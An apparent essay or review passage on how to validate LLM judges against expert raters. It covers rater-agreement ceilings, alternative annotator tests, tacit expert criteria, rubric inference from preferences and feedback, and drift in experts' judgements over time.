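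Ties don't change the range. GDPval scores a comparison 1 if the AI's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work wins, and agreement is one minus the distance between two scores. If one score is a tie and the other is a win, agreement is therefore 0.5. This is the same as averaging agreement on two yes/no questions, whether the AI's work is at least as good as the human's and whether it is strictly better, and the calculation above applies to each.

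A grader that called every comparison a tie would always get at least half credit, so even a score of 50% can be a bad one. A grader that always preferred the human's work would also score fairly well when the AI was weak. Agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work experts could more easily tell from a professional's. The grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts on work by strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own responses. The agreement figures date from when the best model won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues presented an update in 2026 in which the top model reached about 74%, so the older agreement figures may be a poor guide to how well the grader, or the experts, can compare work at that level.

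One way to avoid the ceiling set by rater disagreement is to look separately at items on which all the raters agree. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people rate each of about 30,000 continuations of a conversation. An LLM judge using a five-point scale matched the winning score 34% of the time when only two raters chose it, 38% when three or four did, and 63% when all five did. The raters were hired annotators, not specialists, but the method would work the same way for a panel of doctors. Rater noise is unlikely to explain the 37% of unanimous items that the judge got wrong. However, unanimous items are probably also the easiest, and they made up only about a quarter of the data, so the 63% is not a good estimate of the judge's performance on the rest.

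### One judge, two panels

The analysis so far treats the panel's average opinion as the quality to be predicted. SummEval is unusual in allowing a comparison with a different panel, because five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries as the experts, under the same written instructions. Narayanan compared one set of judge scores with both panels' ratings.

| Quality | Ceiling, experts | Judge with experts | Ceiling, crowd | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd |
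|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.890 | 0.568 | 0.911 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Consistency | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.912 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Fluency | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.908 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Relevance | 0.845 | 0.594 | 0.907 | 0.073 | 0.072 |

The judge does decently when measured against the experts but looks useless when measured against the crowd. Correcting for noise only raises the crowd figure from 0.030 to 0.033 (0.030 divided by 0.911). The correction accounts for errors on which the members of a panel differ, and the crowdworkers didn't differ much: one crowdworker's coherence scores correlated 0.627 with the average of the other four. Whatever they were responding to, they shared it, so it counts towards $q_i$. The two panels have a different $q_i$ for the same summary, and no calculation within one panel can reveal that.

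The judge did not cause the gap either, since the experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tried six judges from the same family, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

The statistic $\eta^2$ measures the share of the variation in scores that a grouping explains. Grouping the summaries by which of the 16 systems wrote them explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on which quality they were rating, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, roughly what chance would produce. Grouping them by source article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores. The crowdworkers seem to have reacted partly to the article and hardly at all to the differences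 between systems, which the benchmark is meant to compare.

This check is free and would have exposed the problem in the crowd's ratings without any expert, but it can't show that a set of ratings is good. Systems also differ in the length of their summaries, so a judge that just gave longer summaries higher scores would pass. In SummEval, the largest judge's scores separated the systems more sharply than the experts' scores did, but that doesn't prove the judge is the better evaluator.

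I don't think the result shows that crowdworkers are poor raters, and neither does Narayanan. The panels differed in procedure as well as membership, and we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. The study also doesn't show that the experts were right. Two schools of experts could differ in the same way without anyone noticing, and few datasets would make it possible to check. Of the 13 resources for testing judges that Narayanan checked, only SummEval allowed this comparison item by item. The HelpSteer datasets would also overstate the ceiling, because their builders dropped the ratings that agreed least.

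### Tests for replacing a rater

Another expert may be a better standard for an evaluator than perfection, because that is usually the practical alternative. Several researchers have proposed ways to compare evaluators with experts directly.

Resnick and colleagues express the comparison as a number of raters. They set aside one rater's label for each item, predict it from the labels of $k$ other raters, and score the prediction. Repeating this for increasing $k$ gives a curve that shows how the score improves with panel size. An evaluator's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve matches the evaluator's score. An early classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia was equivalent to 7.6 raters, and a classifier of the credibility of news events to about half of one, though the raters in these cases were not experts. By the same logic, the judge in the coherence example is equivalent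 to less than one expert, since it correlated 0.57 with the panel and another expert would have correlated about 0.67.

The method of combining raters can greatly change how good an evaluator looks, and a poor method can make it look better than it should. Resnick and colleagues also tested how well the number of votes for an image on Reddit predicts which of two images people prefer. When they combined the human labels as well as possible, the votes were worth 2.4 raters. When they used the raw proportion of labels, which treats one person's choice as a certainty, the votes were worth 11.4.

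They also argue against scoring an evaluator on the majority vote, at least where experts legitimately differ. Suppose experts are unanimous on four comparisons out of ten and split 60 to 40 on the other six. Evaluator X agrees with the experts on the four unanimous comparisons and with the minority on the other six. Evaluator Y disagrees with the experts on the unanimous comparisons and agrees with the majority on the rest.

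| Evaluator | Average match with individual experts | Match with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| X | 64% | 40% |
| Y | 36% | 60% |

Scoring against the majority vote ranks Y above X, although Y contradicts every expert on the clearest cases. Y is better if there is a hidden right answer that the majority always finds and a mistake on a close case does as much harm as any other. For judgements of taste or professional priorities, X is the better choice. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. They also prove that when a right answer exists but nobody can observe it, no panel size is guaranteed to rank two classifiers correctly.

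Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison between an LLM and human raters into a yes/no decision. Their procedure removes one rater at a time and checks, on each item, whether the LLM or the removed rater comes closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts as a success for both. The LLM beats the removed rater if its share of successes is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the raters. The test requires at least three raters and, in many cases, only 50 to 100 items.

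Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts, so an LLM can still win if it comes at least as close as the expert on 65% of items while the expert comes at least as close as the LLM on 80%. An LLM that passes the test may therefore be somewhat worse than an expert but much cheaper, which may be a good reason to use it.

Six LLMs from 2024 all failed on SummEval's expert ratings when given only instructions, though two passed after seeing four example ratings. GPT-4o's scores correlated 0.54 with the experts' and were at least as close as an expert's on 48% of items. A small Mistral model had a correlation of 0.12 but a share of 62%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this mismatch partly to an uneven spread of scores. If most summaries deserve the same high score, a judge that nearly always gives it will often be close, even if it can't tell good summaries from bad ones.

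Their test requires the same people to rate all the items, which large projects rarely manage. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human ratings for each item, replace one with the LLM's, and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. They repeat this on many random samples of the items to show how much the result could vary by chance. By default, the LLM passes if disagreement (one minus alpha) grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. If the human alpha is 0.40, for example, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.34. In tests of 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, 71 of 201 LLM-dataset combinations passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed with the best of several prompts.

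Omar and colleagues state that the test covers only the signal that raters share, and they advise against using it when alpha is below 0.2. An LLM can pass while ignoring a minority school of thought, because the rating it replaces could come from anyone in the pool. When this matters, they suggest running the test separately for each group. A pass with one panel also doesn't show how the LLM would do with another, as the SummEval crowd ratings demonstrate.

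### When several ratings are correct

These tests all treat a rating as a person's considered view, but an expert who finds two answers equally defensible still has to give a single rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate. They separate three reasons ratings vary: people interpret the task differently, make slips, and choose differently when more than one option seems reasonable.

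Suppose 100 doctors must say whether a reply is harmful, and all of them think both "yes" and "no" are defensible because the patient's history is missing. Forced to choose, 80 say no. One LLM judge also rates both answers as defensible but answers yes when forced to choose, so it matches 20% of the doctors. Another rates only "no" as defensible and matches 80%. The second judge scores higher on the usual test, although only the first shares the doctors' view. A developer who relied on this test to choose a judge for holding back any reply that doctors could reasonably call harmful would pick the second, which would let this reply through.

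Guerdan and colleagues propose asking both the raters and the judge to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option also works if the instructions say exactly when to use it. They compared five commercial LLMs as judges of toxic comments, and the one selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by theirs. This result comes from a single task, and their analysis assumes that all raters choose between reasonable answers in the same way, which the psychiatrists with their different priorities probably wouldn't. Their basic criticism still seems right to me, because if the experts had no way to record that two answers were acceptable, no statistic can recover that from the answers they ticked.

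### When the evaluator may be better than its raters

A panel's ratings can show, in a limited sense, that an evaluator is better than a single panel member. On the coherence figures, an evaluator that correlated above 0.67 with the three experts' average would predict that average better than a fourth expert could, and one that correlated above 0.79 would predict it better than a second panel could. The highest correlation a perfect evaluator could reach was estimated at 0.89 or 0.92, depending on how severity was treated, and this uncertainty is too large for the test to distinguish an excellent evaluator from a perfect one. More experts per item would help, since ten would raise the ceiling to about 0.96.

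Adding more experts won't help if they all make the same mistake. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test reproduces the panel's majority vote or its average score. An evaluator that spots the edge of a tumour that three doctors all missed therefore scores lower for it. Once an evaluator can catch such mistakes, a lower score could mean that it has become either worse or better than its raters.

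Getting past this limit requires evidence that doesn't come from the panel. Resnick and colleagues point out that objective answers often become available later, as when a biopsy shows whether there was a tumour, an investigation establishes whether there was fraud, or a forecast can be compared with what happened. Even a modest sample of such cases is useful, because it tests the experts and the evaluator against the same standard. Where no outcome will become available, a developer can still create a few known answers, for example by inserting a serious calculation error into a sound financial report and checking whether the score drops. Another option is to give a new expert the cases on which the evaluator and panel differ, with both verdicts and their reasons, but without revealing which came from a machine. That works best for errors someone can point to, such as a wrong dose or a missed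 precedent. If the dispute is over whether warmth matters more than caution, "better than the experts" has no clear meaning, and a developer can check only whether the evaluator applies a chosen priority consistently.

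## Criteria that experts use but do not state

An evaluator can apply an expert's priorities consistently only if its developer knows what those priorities are, and asking the expert often isn't enough to find out. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and called the part we can't tell tacit knowledge. People need tacit knowledge even when they have written rules. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time.

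The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes tacit knowledge held in the body, such as how to ride a bicycle, from collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a social group and which newcomers pick up by taking part. A news editor's sense of what makes a story is collective tacit knowledge.

For someone training an evaluator, it also matters why a criterion is missing from the written instructions, which the ratings alone don't show. Sometimes nobody asked the expert about it. A lawyer may never mention that a memo should answer the client's actual question, because every lawyer knows it. In other cases, the expert has tried to explain the criterion and can't, or would reject it on seeing it written down, as a reviewer might on learning that neat formatting raised their scores.

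### Comparing what experts say with what they do

Psychologists look for unstated criteria with a method called policy capturing. They ask an expert to rate many items, describe each item by a list of measured features, and find the weighted sum of features that best predicts the ratings:

$$\hat{y}_i=b_0+\sum_{j=1}^{J}b_j\,x_{ij}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted rating of item $i$, $x_{ij}$ is the item's value on feature $j$, $b_j$ is the fitted weight of that feature, and $b_0$ is a constant. If all the features are on the same scale, a larger weight means more influence on the ratings. Goldberg's formulas for the 29 psychologists were of this type, but he was interested in their accuracy. Researchers use policy capturing to find the weights themselves. They ask the expert to divide 100 points among the features by importance, then compare the answer with the fitted weights.

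The invented figures below are for an analyst who has rated 200 start-ups.

| Feature | Points the analyst assigns | Share of the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 35 | 70 |
| Quality of management | 35 | 10 |
| Debt | 25 | 0 |
| Polish of the pitch | 5 | 20 |

The analyst seems to rely on growth far more than they realise, and to be swayed by a good pitch. But the zero weight on debt may be misleading. If none of the 200 firms had much debt, we can't tell from the ratings how the analyst would treat a firm that did. If fast-growing firms also tend to have good managers, the regression can't reliably separate their effects on the ratings. And if the analyst worries about debt only when growth is slow, a single average weight will understate how much debt matters.

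Experts can make conditional judgements. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks described by 11 factors. For both brokers, the effect of one factor on their ratings depended substantially on the values of others.

The classic finding about self-knowledge is that people overstate how much they use minor features and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. It comes from *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971), a long review of studies of judgement. A later experiment, *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, also found that fitted weights reproduced people's judgements better than the weights they reported. This comparison favours the fitted weights, because the regression is fitted to judgements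 by the same person. Reported weights did about as well, with very similar predictions, for people who described their own approach as a simple weighted sum.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, were more pessimistic, concluding that we may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind our judgements. They reviewed experiments, mostly on people without special expertise. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by naming a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. By this account, a psychiatrist who explains a score may be describing what psychiatrists are supposed to look for.

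Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, describes a debate over whether people can accurately report their own thinking. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended such reports under suitable conditions. People forget and invent more when they explain their thinking after a task than when they think aloud during it, so a developer who wants an expert's reasons should collect them while the expert is scoring.

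*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a modern form of policy capturing to seven researchers in quantum algorithms. A language model scored research proposals on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. Each researcher then compared 15 pairs of proposals, and the method adjusted a general set of weights to fit that researcher's choices. It could also add conditional rules to cover cases like the stockbrokers'.

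Fan and colleagues tested the predictions on ten more pairs per researcher. A prediction earned credit only if it was right with the proposals in both orders, and it earned more if the researcher had been confident. The general model scored 0.680, personal weights 0.679, and personal weights with rules 0.693. The gain from adding rules amounts to about one of the 70 test pairs. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so individual tastes exist, but 15 comparisons reveal little about them.

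### Nine experts and their stated criteria

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an expert's stated criteria help a model predict that expert's scores. AI systems generated business proposals from patents, and three language technology researchers and six IT professionals scored the proposals on six dimensions. Each expert later filled in a questionnaire about their professional background, criteria for each dimension, and reasons for the scores they gave a few example proposals.

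The model was Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues adapted it to each expert with AlphaEdit, which inserts information by making targeted changes to a model's parameters. They supplied background information alone, then background and criteria, then background, criteria and the example reasoning. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

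| Expert | Accuracy with background only | Change with criteria | Change with criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 31.9% | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 23.3% | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 20.3% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 22.8% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 28.2% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 31.7% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 34.4% | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 38.6% | −4.3 | −12.9 |

Adding criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' knowledge is tacit, so that their written criteria leave out what drives their scores.

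The evidence for a real drop is modest. The percentages are consistent with test sets of roughly 40 to 150 scores per expert. At those sizes, adding criteria led to eight fewer correct predictions for expert G and only one to three fewer for each of the six others whose accuracy fell. If criteria made no difference on average, at least seven of the eight experts would still move in the same direction about 7% of the time.

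Even if the drop is real, it has good explanations other than tacit knowledge. Lin and colleagues collected the questionnaire after the original scoring, and acknowledge that the criteria may be later rationalisations. The experts' standards may also have shifted by then, since many scores changed when they rescored some proposals about three months later. A larger model might make better use of the same text.

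The editing method is an even bigger problem. Researchers developed model editing mainly to change facts, such as who holds an office. A scoring criterion is a rule that the model has to apply to proposals it has never seen, and inserting a sentence about the rule may not teach the model to follow it. The study did not compare editing with putting the criteria in the model's instructions, which is how most LLM judges receive a rubric. Its prompts contained only the standard descriptions of the dimensions and, in one version, examples of scores. The study also did not test editing in a different expert's criteria. If that lowered accuracy just as much, the harm would come from the extra text rather than from what the expert left out.

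The results by dimension are more striking. The table shows average accuracy before editing and at the best point during it.

| Dimension | Before editing | Best after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18.2% | 44.5% |
| Market size | 20.2% | 41.2% |
| Specificity | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| Competitive advantage | 11.7% | 12.9% |
| Need validity | 4.1% | 8.9% |
| Innovativeness | 1.2% | 6.6% |

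Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that experts can judge the top three dimensions from the proposal itself, while the others require outside knowledge or value judgements. Market size fits this explanation badly, because they elsewhere list it among the dimensions that often require outside knowledge, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge it without some.

The lowest figures probably have a simpler cause. Random guessing on a five-point scale would be right 20% of the time, so a model that matches the experts' innovativeness scores only 1% of the time is making a systematic mistake, perhaps by being too generous. Subtracting a point or two from every score might fix much of that without any insight into what the experts find innovative. Exact-match accuracy can't distinguish a difference in severity from a difference in criteria, but the correlation between the model's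 scores and the experts' would.

### How much of a preference fits into words

Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million real-life judgements instead of asking anyone for criteria. The judgements include which papers a conference accepted, which patents examiners granted, which code changes a project adopted and which jokes readers voted for. These make up 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They then compared three kinds of model on each task.

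The most limited kind uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change passes its tests. The researchers call what it captures the verifiable component. The next kind adds criteria written in words, such as whether a proof has no hidden assumptions, and an LLM applies them to each text. The resulting improvement is the articulable component. The researchers used four automated methods to find criteria. In one, an LLM reads texts along with their outcomes, proposes criteria that might explain the outcomes, sees which texts the criteria got wrong, and proposes more.

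The full model is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on the texts themselves as well as the criterion scores. Whatever it predicts beyond the stated criteria is the "articulability gap", the candidate for tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues measure all of this with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the stated criteria capture is

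$$\text{articulated share}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}}-0.5}$$

For votes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, which gives $0.165/0.292$, or 57%.

| What the models predicted | Who decided | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|
| Place on a best-of list of stories | Editors or judges | about 100% |
| Votes for jokes | Readers | about 85% |
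| Prizes for academic papers | Prize committees | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | Reviewers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | Other researchers | 58% |
| Votes for short stories | Readers | 57% |

In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, the share was at least 85% overall, though lower on some individual tasks. The verifiable component varied more, from 13% to 80% of the predictable preference. Even in mathematics, automatic checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55). Criteria expressed in words, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, predicted this better, with an AUC of about 0.65.

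On the story task, criteria that the search missed seem to explain little of the gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to only 0.665. Based on the share of new criteria in the latest round of proposals, the researchers estimated that the AUC would level off at 0.668 with a longer search. Better grading instructions and stronger judges helped somewhat but didn't close the gap on any task.

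Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out some alternatives to tacit knowledge as an explanation for the gap, but they do not claim that tacit knowledge explains it. Missing context may still account for some of the gap. When two people read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, they often found them novel. Novelty is easy to state as a criterion, but a judge can recognise it only by knowing what else people have written. The full model has trained on thousands of texts from the same source, whereas the LLM applying the criteria reads one at a time. A developer could supply the missing context by showing the judge earlier work.

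The study also measures what automated methods put into words, which may differ from what the decision-makers could have said, and many of the decision-makers weren't experts. Decisions by editors, judges and prize committees were the easiest to articulate, and popular votes were the hardest. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), which is consistent with Collins's idea of knowledge that belongs to a group. In peer review, the most relevant case for an evaluator of expert work, more than a third of the predictable preference remained unexplained.

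### Inferring a rubric from preferences

If experts can't list their criteria reliably, a developer can try to infer them from the experts' choices. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that infers criteria from a set of preference pairs without training a model.

For each pair, an LLM writes criteria that would explain the preference. A judge then applies them to the same pair. If it picks the wrong response, the LLM revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. After every ten pairs, the method reduces the growing pool to a varied set. It represents the meaning of each criterion as a list of numbers and looks for the set $R$ with the highest coding rate:

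$$C(R)=\frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E_R^{\top}E_R\right)$$

$E_R$ is a matrix with one column per criterion, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. If every column has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The method therefore favours criteria that add new information, and stops when further pairs no longer add enough.

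In the main experiment, the method stopped after 70 pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. It had produced about 60 criteria, which an LLM then grouped under five headings. With this rubric, an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, up from 74.4%. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible. But their results also include another trained reward model of similar size that scored 86.5%, so the rubric hasn't made large datasets unnecessary.

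The rubric also probably contains little that was specific to the human raters. Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with preferences from GPT-4 in place of human ones. Across four tests, the 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.6% with the human-derived rubric and 84.4% with the GPT-4 one. Both rubrics may mainly prompt the judge to apply criteria for good answers that language models have already learned. The internal check can't settle this, because it shows only that a criterion is enough to justify a choice, and the person who chose may have had another reason. A better test would be to infer a rubric from one expert's choices and see whether it predicts that expert's later choices better than it predicts a colleague's. Xie and colleagues also warn that a rubric from general conversations may miss what matters in specialised fields.

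### Learning from comments in the margin

A preference shows which response an expert liked better, but a comment also shows where in the text something went wrong. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts from documents in which reviewers have commented on particular passages. Reviewers write such comments as they read, so they have less time to invent reasons than someone who fills in a questionnaire months later.

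An LLM first reads the comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion specifies when it applies, what concern to raise, and how it differs from similar criteria, and includes some examples. To test the rubric, the method uses it to predict the reviewer's comment on each passage. A second LLM compares each prediction with the real comment, scores the prediction from 0 to 10, and explains the score. A third LLM call revises the rubric, using a record of which criteria led to which predictions. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that did best on held-out documents.

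The first draft of the criteria for research proposals had five items, such as flagging claims without citations. The final version had nine and covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. It also included things to praise, such as well-stated limitations, which a developer who asked only about faults would have missed.

Over nine tasks, the average score for predicted comments rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 with the final version, so most of the benefit came from summarising the comments once. The average rose by 0.6 points on the only two tasks that used comments written by people, compared with 2.4 on the other seven. An LLM had written the comments for those seven from existing rubrics, so the method was recovering criteria that somebody had already stated.

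On the six tasks where the researchers compared the final rubric with an existing one, the final rubric covered more of the right criteria than the first draft but also included slightly more inappropriate ones. An LLM did all the scoring, and Yoshida and colleagues say that its agreement with human judgement needs further checking. The method also receives the passages that reviewers commented on, so it does not have to learn which passages deserve a comment. It also cannot learn a standard that reviewers apply but do not mention, such as a general impression that lowers their opinion of the whole proposal.

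### Written feedback instead of bare scores

Written feedback can also train an evaluator directly. Ye and Benton (2026) studied this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using a stronger AI model as the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 gave feedback on short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small model, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave feedback on Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI safety experiments. Each piece of feedback consisted of a detailed assessment and a score.

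Because expert feedback is expensive, a weaker evaluator based on the same model as the writer did most of the scoring during training. In the basic procedure, the writer trains against this evaluator for a while, the expert assesses a sample of the new outputs, and the evaluator learns from those assessments before training resumes. Ye and Benton measured progress as the percentage closed of the gap between the writer's original performance and the level it reached when the expert scored every output.

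| How the evaluator used expert feedback | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (it used the expert's grading instructions) | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric written from the feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Training on the written feedback, less data | about 80% | 100% |
| Training on the written feedback, more data | 100% | 100% |

For the stories, the rubric needed about 3,000 expert assessments, roughly a fiftieth of what full expert scoring used, but performance hardly improved after the first rubric, even when the researchers wrote new ones from fresh feedback. For the experiment plans, the rubric did no better than the plain grading instructions. Training on the written feedback required more data but came much closer to the expert's standard.

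Ye and Benton also trained an evaluator for the stories on the expert's scores alone, using as many assessments as in the last row of the table. In every round, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps. But an evaluator that learned from the written comments without the scores did as well as one that had both.

This is good evidence that explanations carry information that scores don't. However, the evaluators trained on feedback wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the one trained on scores gave a number directly. Some of the advantage may therefore come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the content of the expert's comments.

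The results may also be too optimistic for human experts. The AI expert wrote its assessment before choosing a score, so the score could follow from the text. Human experts often decide first and explain afterwards. Spangher and colleagues cite accounts of judges who decide by hunch and then find reasons, and of markers who use written criteria to justify an overall impression. If an expert's comments are partly such justifications, an evaluator that learns to reproduce the comments will learn the justifications along with the expert's actual reasons.

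### Choosing between a rubric and a fitted model

A rubric's great advantage is that people can read it. If an evaluator gives a good financial report a low score, the developer can find the criterion responsible and ask an expert whether it is sensible. But a rubric leaves out any qualities that nobody managed to write down, and a system trained against it is not rewarded for preserving them.

A model fitted to expert ratings can pick up what the experts' stated criteria leave out. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, the criteria and the full model sometimes selected different papers from the same group. When one of them selected the paper that reviewers had accepted, it was the full model about twice as often as the criteria. The full model did better on 13 of 16 tasks of this kind.

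A fitted model also picks up cues that have nothing to do with quality. Spangher and colleagues searched their data for such cues and found, for example, that the time of posting can affect votes. On the story task, removing the effects of these cues lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 towards an estimated floor of 0.73. At 0.73, the stated criteria would account for 72% of the predictable preference instead of 57%, so a good part of what looked like unstated taste came from cues unrelated to quality.

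Xie and colleagues offer some evidence on how training on each kind of evaluator affects a system. They trained a chatbot on preferences from their rubric-guided judge and used figures from an earlier paper to compare it with the same chatbot trained on preferences from a conventional reward model. The table shows how many percentage points each trained version gained over the original chatbot on two benchmarks, before and after a statistical correction for length or style.

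| Source of the preferences | AlpacaEval | Corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 11.3 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Rubric | 9.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 14.2 |

After correction, the rubric produced a larger gain than the reward model on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, more than half of the reward model's gain disappeared after correction for length, which suggests that it had partly taught the chatbot to write longer answers. Xie and colleagues make the same criticism on Arena-Hard, where the chatbot's win rate fell from 55.1% to 50.3% after correction. But the original chatbot's win rate fell further, from 51.3% to 42.8%, so training had made the chatbot less dependent on style on that benchmark.

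A developer can write a rubric and check it against expert judgements before using it, rather than rely on either kind of evaluator alone. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain each grade. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether a query keeps the names and dates in the original question, and compared the resulting scores with grades they had held back. The weights came from the experts' own estimates of importance, a kind of self-report that policy-capturing studies have found unreliable. A developer could also fit the weights to some of the grades, then test both sets of weights on the rest to decide which to use.

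Expert review is also useful for the cases where a rubric and a fitted model disagree most. If the expert agrees with the fitted model's rating and can say why, the developer can write that reason down as a new criterion. If the expert agrees but can't say why, the developer can test suspected cues one at a time. For example, if the model seems to give long memos higher scores, the developer can lengthen a sound memo without adding anything useful and ask several experts which version is better, without telling them what changed. If they prefer the original, the model has learned an accidental cue, but if they prefer the padded version, the experts themselves are biased towards length.

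## Changes in an expert's judgements over time

When an expert scores the same memo differently in January and June, the best training target depends on why the scores differ. If one of the scores was a slip, the average of the two is better than either. If the expert's standards have drifted, the older ratings follow a standard the expert no longer holds, and averaging mixes it with the current one.

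### Telling noise from drift

Repeated ratings of the same items help separate occasion noise, severity drift and criteria drift, because each leaves a different pattern. In the invented example below, an expert scores six reports in January and again in June. Each of the last three columns shows what the June scores might look like if only one kind of change had occurred.

| Report | Cites sources | January | June, occasion noise | June, severity drift | June, criteria drift |
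|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | Yes | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | No | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | No | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | No | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Occasion noise moves scores up and down regardless of whether a report cites sources. Severity drift lowers every score by a point, so the ranking stays the same. With criteria drift, reports that cite sources gain a point and the others lose one. The average stays at 6, so a team that tracked only averages would miss the change. The share of unchanged scores doesn't distinguish the two kinds of drift either, since it is zero for both.

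Real ratings mix these patterns, and ratings from two dates aren't enough to distinguish a lasting change from a bad week. Adding a third date makes this possible, because scores recover after a bad week. Repeating some items after a few days and others after several months also helps. Disagreement over the short gap shows roughly how much occasion noise to expect, and any extra disagreement over the long gap is probably drift. If the short gap is too short, raters may remember their first answer. Criteria drift is the hardest to find because someone has to record the relevant feature. One way to find it is to do policy capturing separately on the January and June ratings and compare the fitted weights.

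Re-rating takes time and money, and Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, warns that the extra work can make raters careless. Amidei instead proposes checking whether an expert's comparisons within one session are consistent, so that an expert who prefers memo A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Random answers pass this test 48% of the time if raters can declare ties, because 13 of the 27 possible answer patterns are consistent, and 75% of the time if they can't. An expert who passes on 90 of 100 sets of three memos therefore has a chance-corrected score of 0.81 with ties allowed, but only 0.60 without them.

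A transitivity test checks whether an expert who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It works poorly for vague criteria such as overall quality, because an expert may judge one pair on accuracy and the next on style. It also misses drift between sessions, since an expert can be consistent in both January and June while following different standards. A team could adapt the test by asking the expert to compare A with B and B with C in January, and A with C in June, so that the expert never sees the same pair twice.

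### How often people repeat their own judgements

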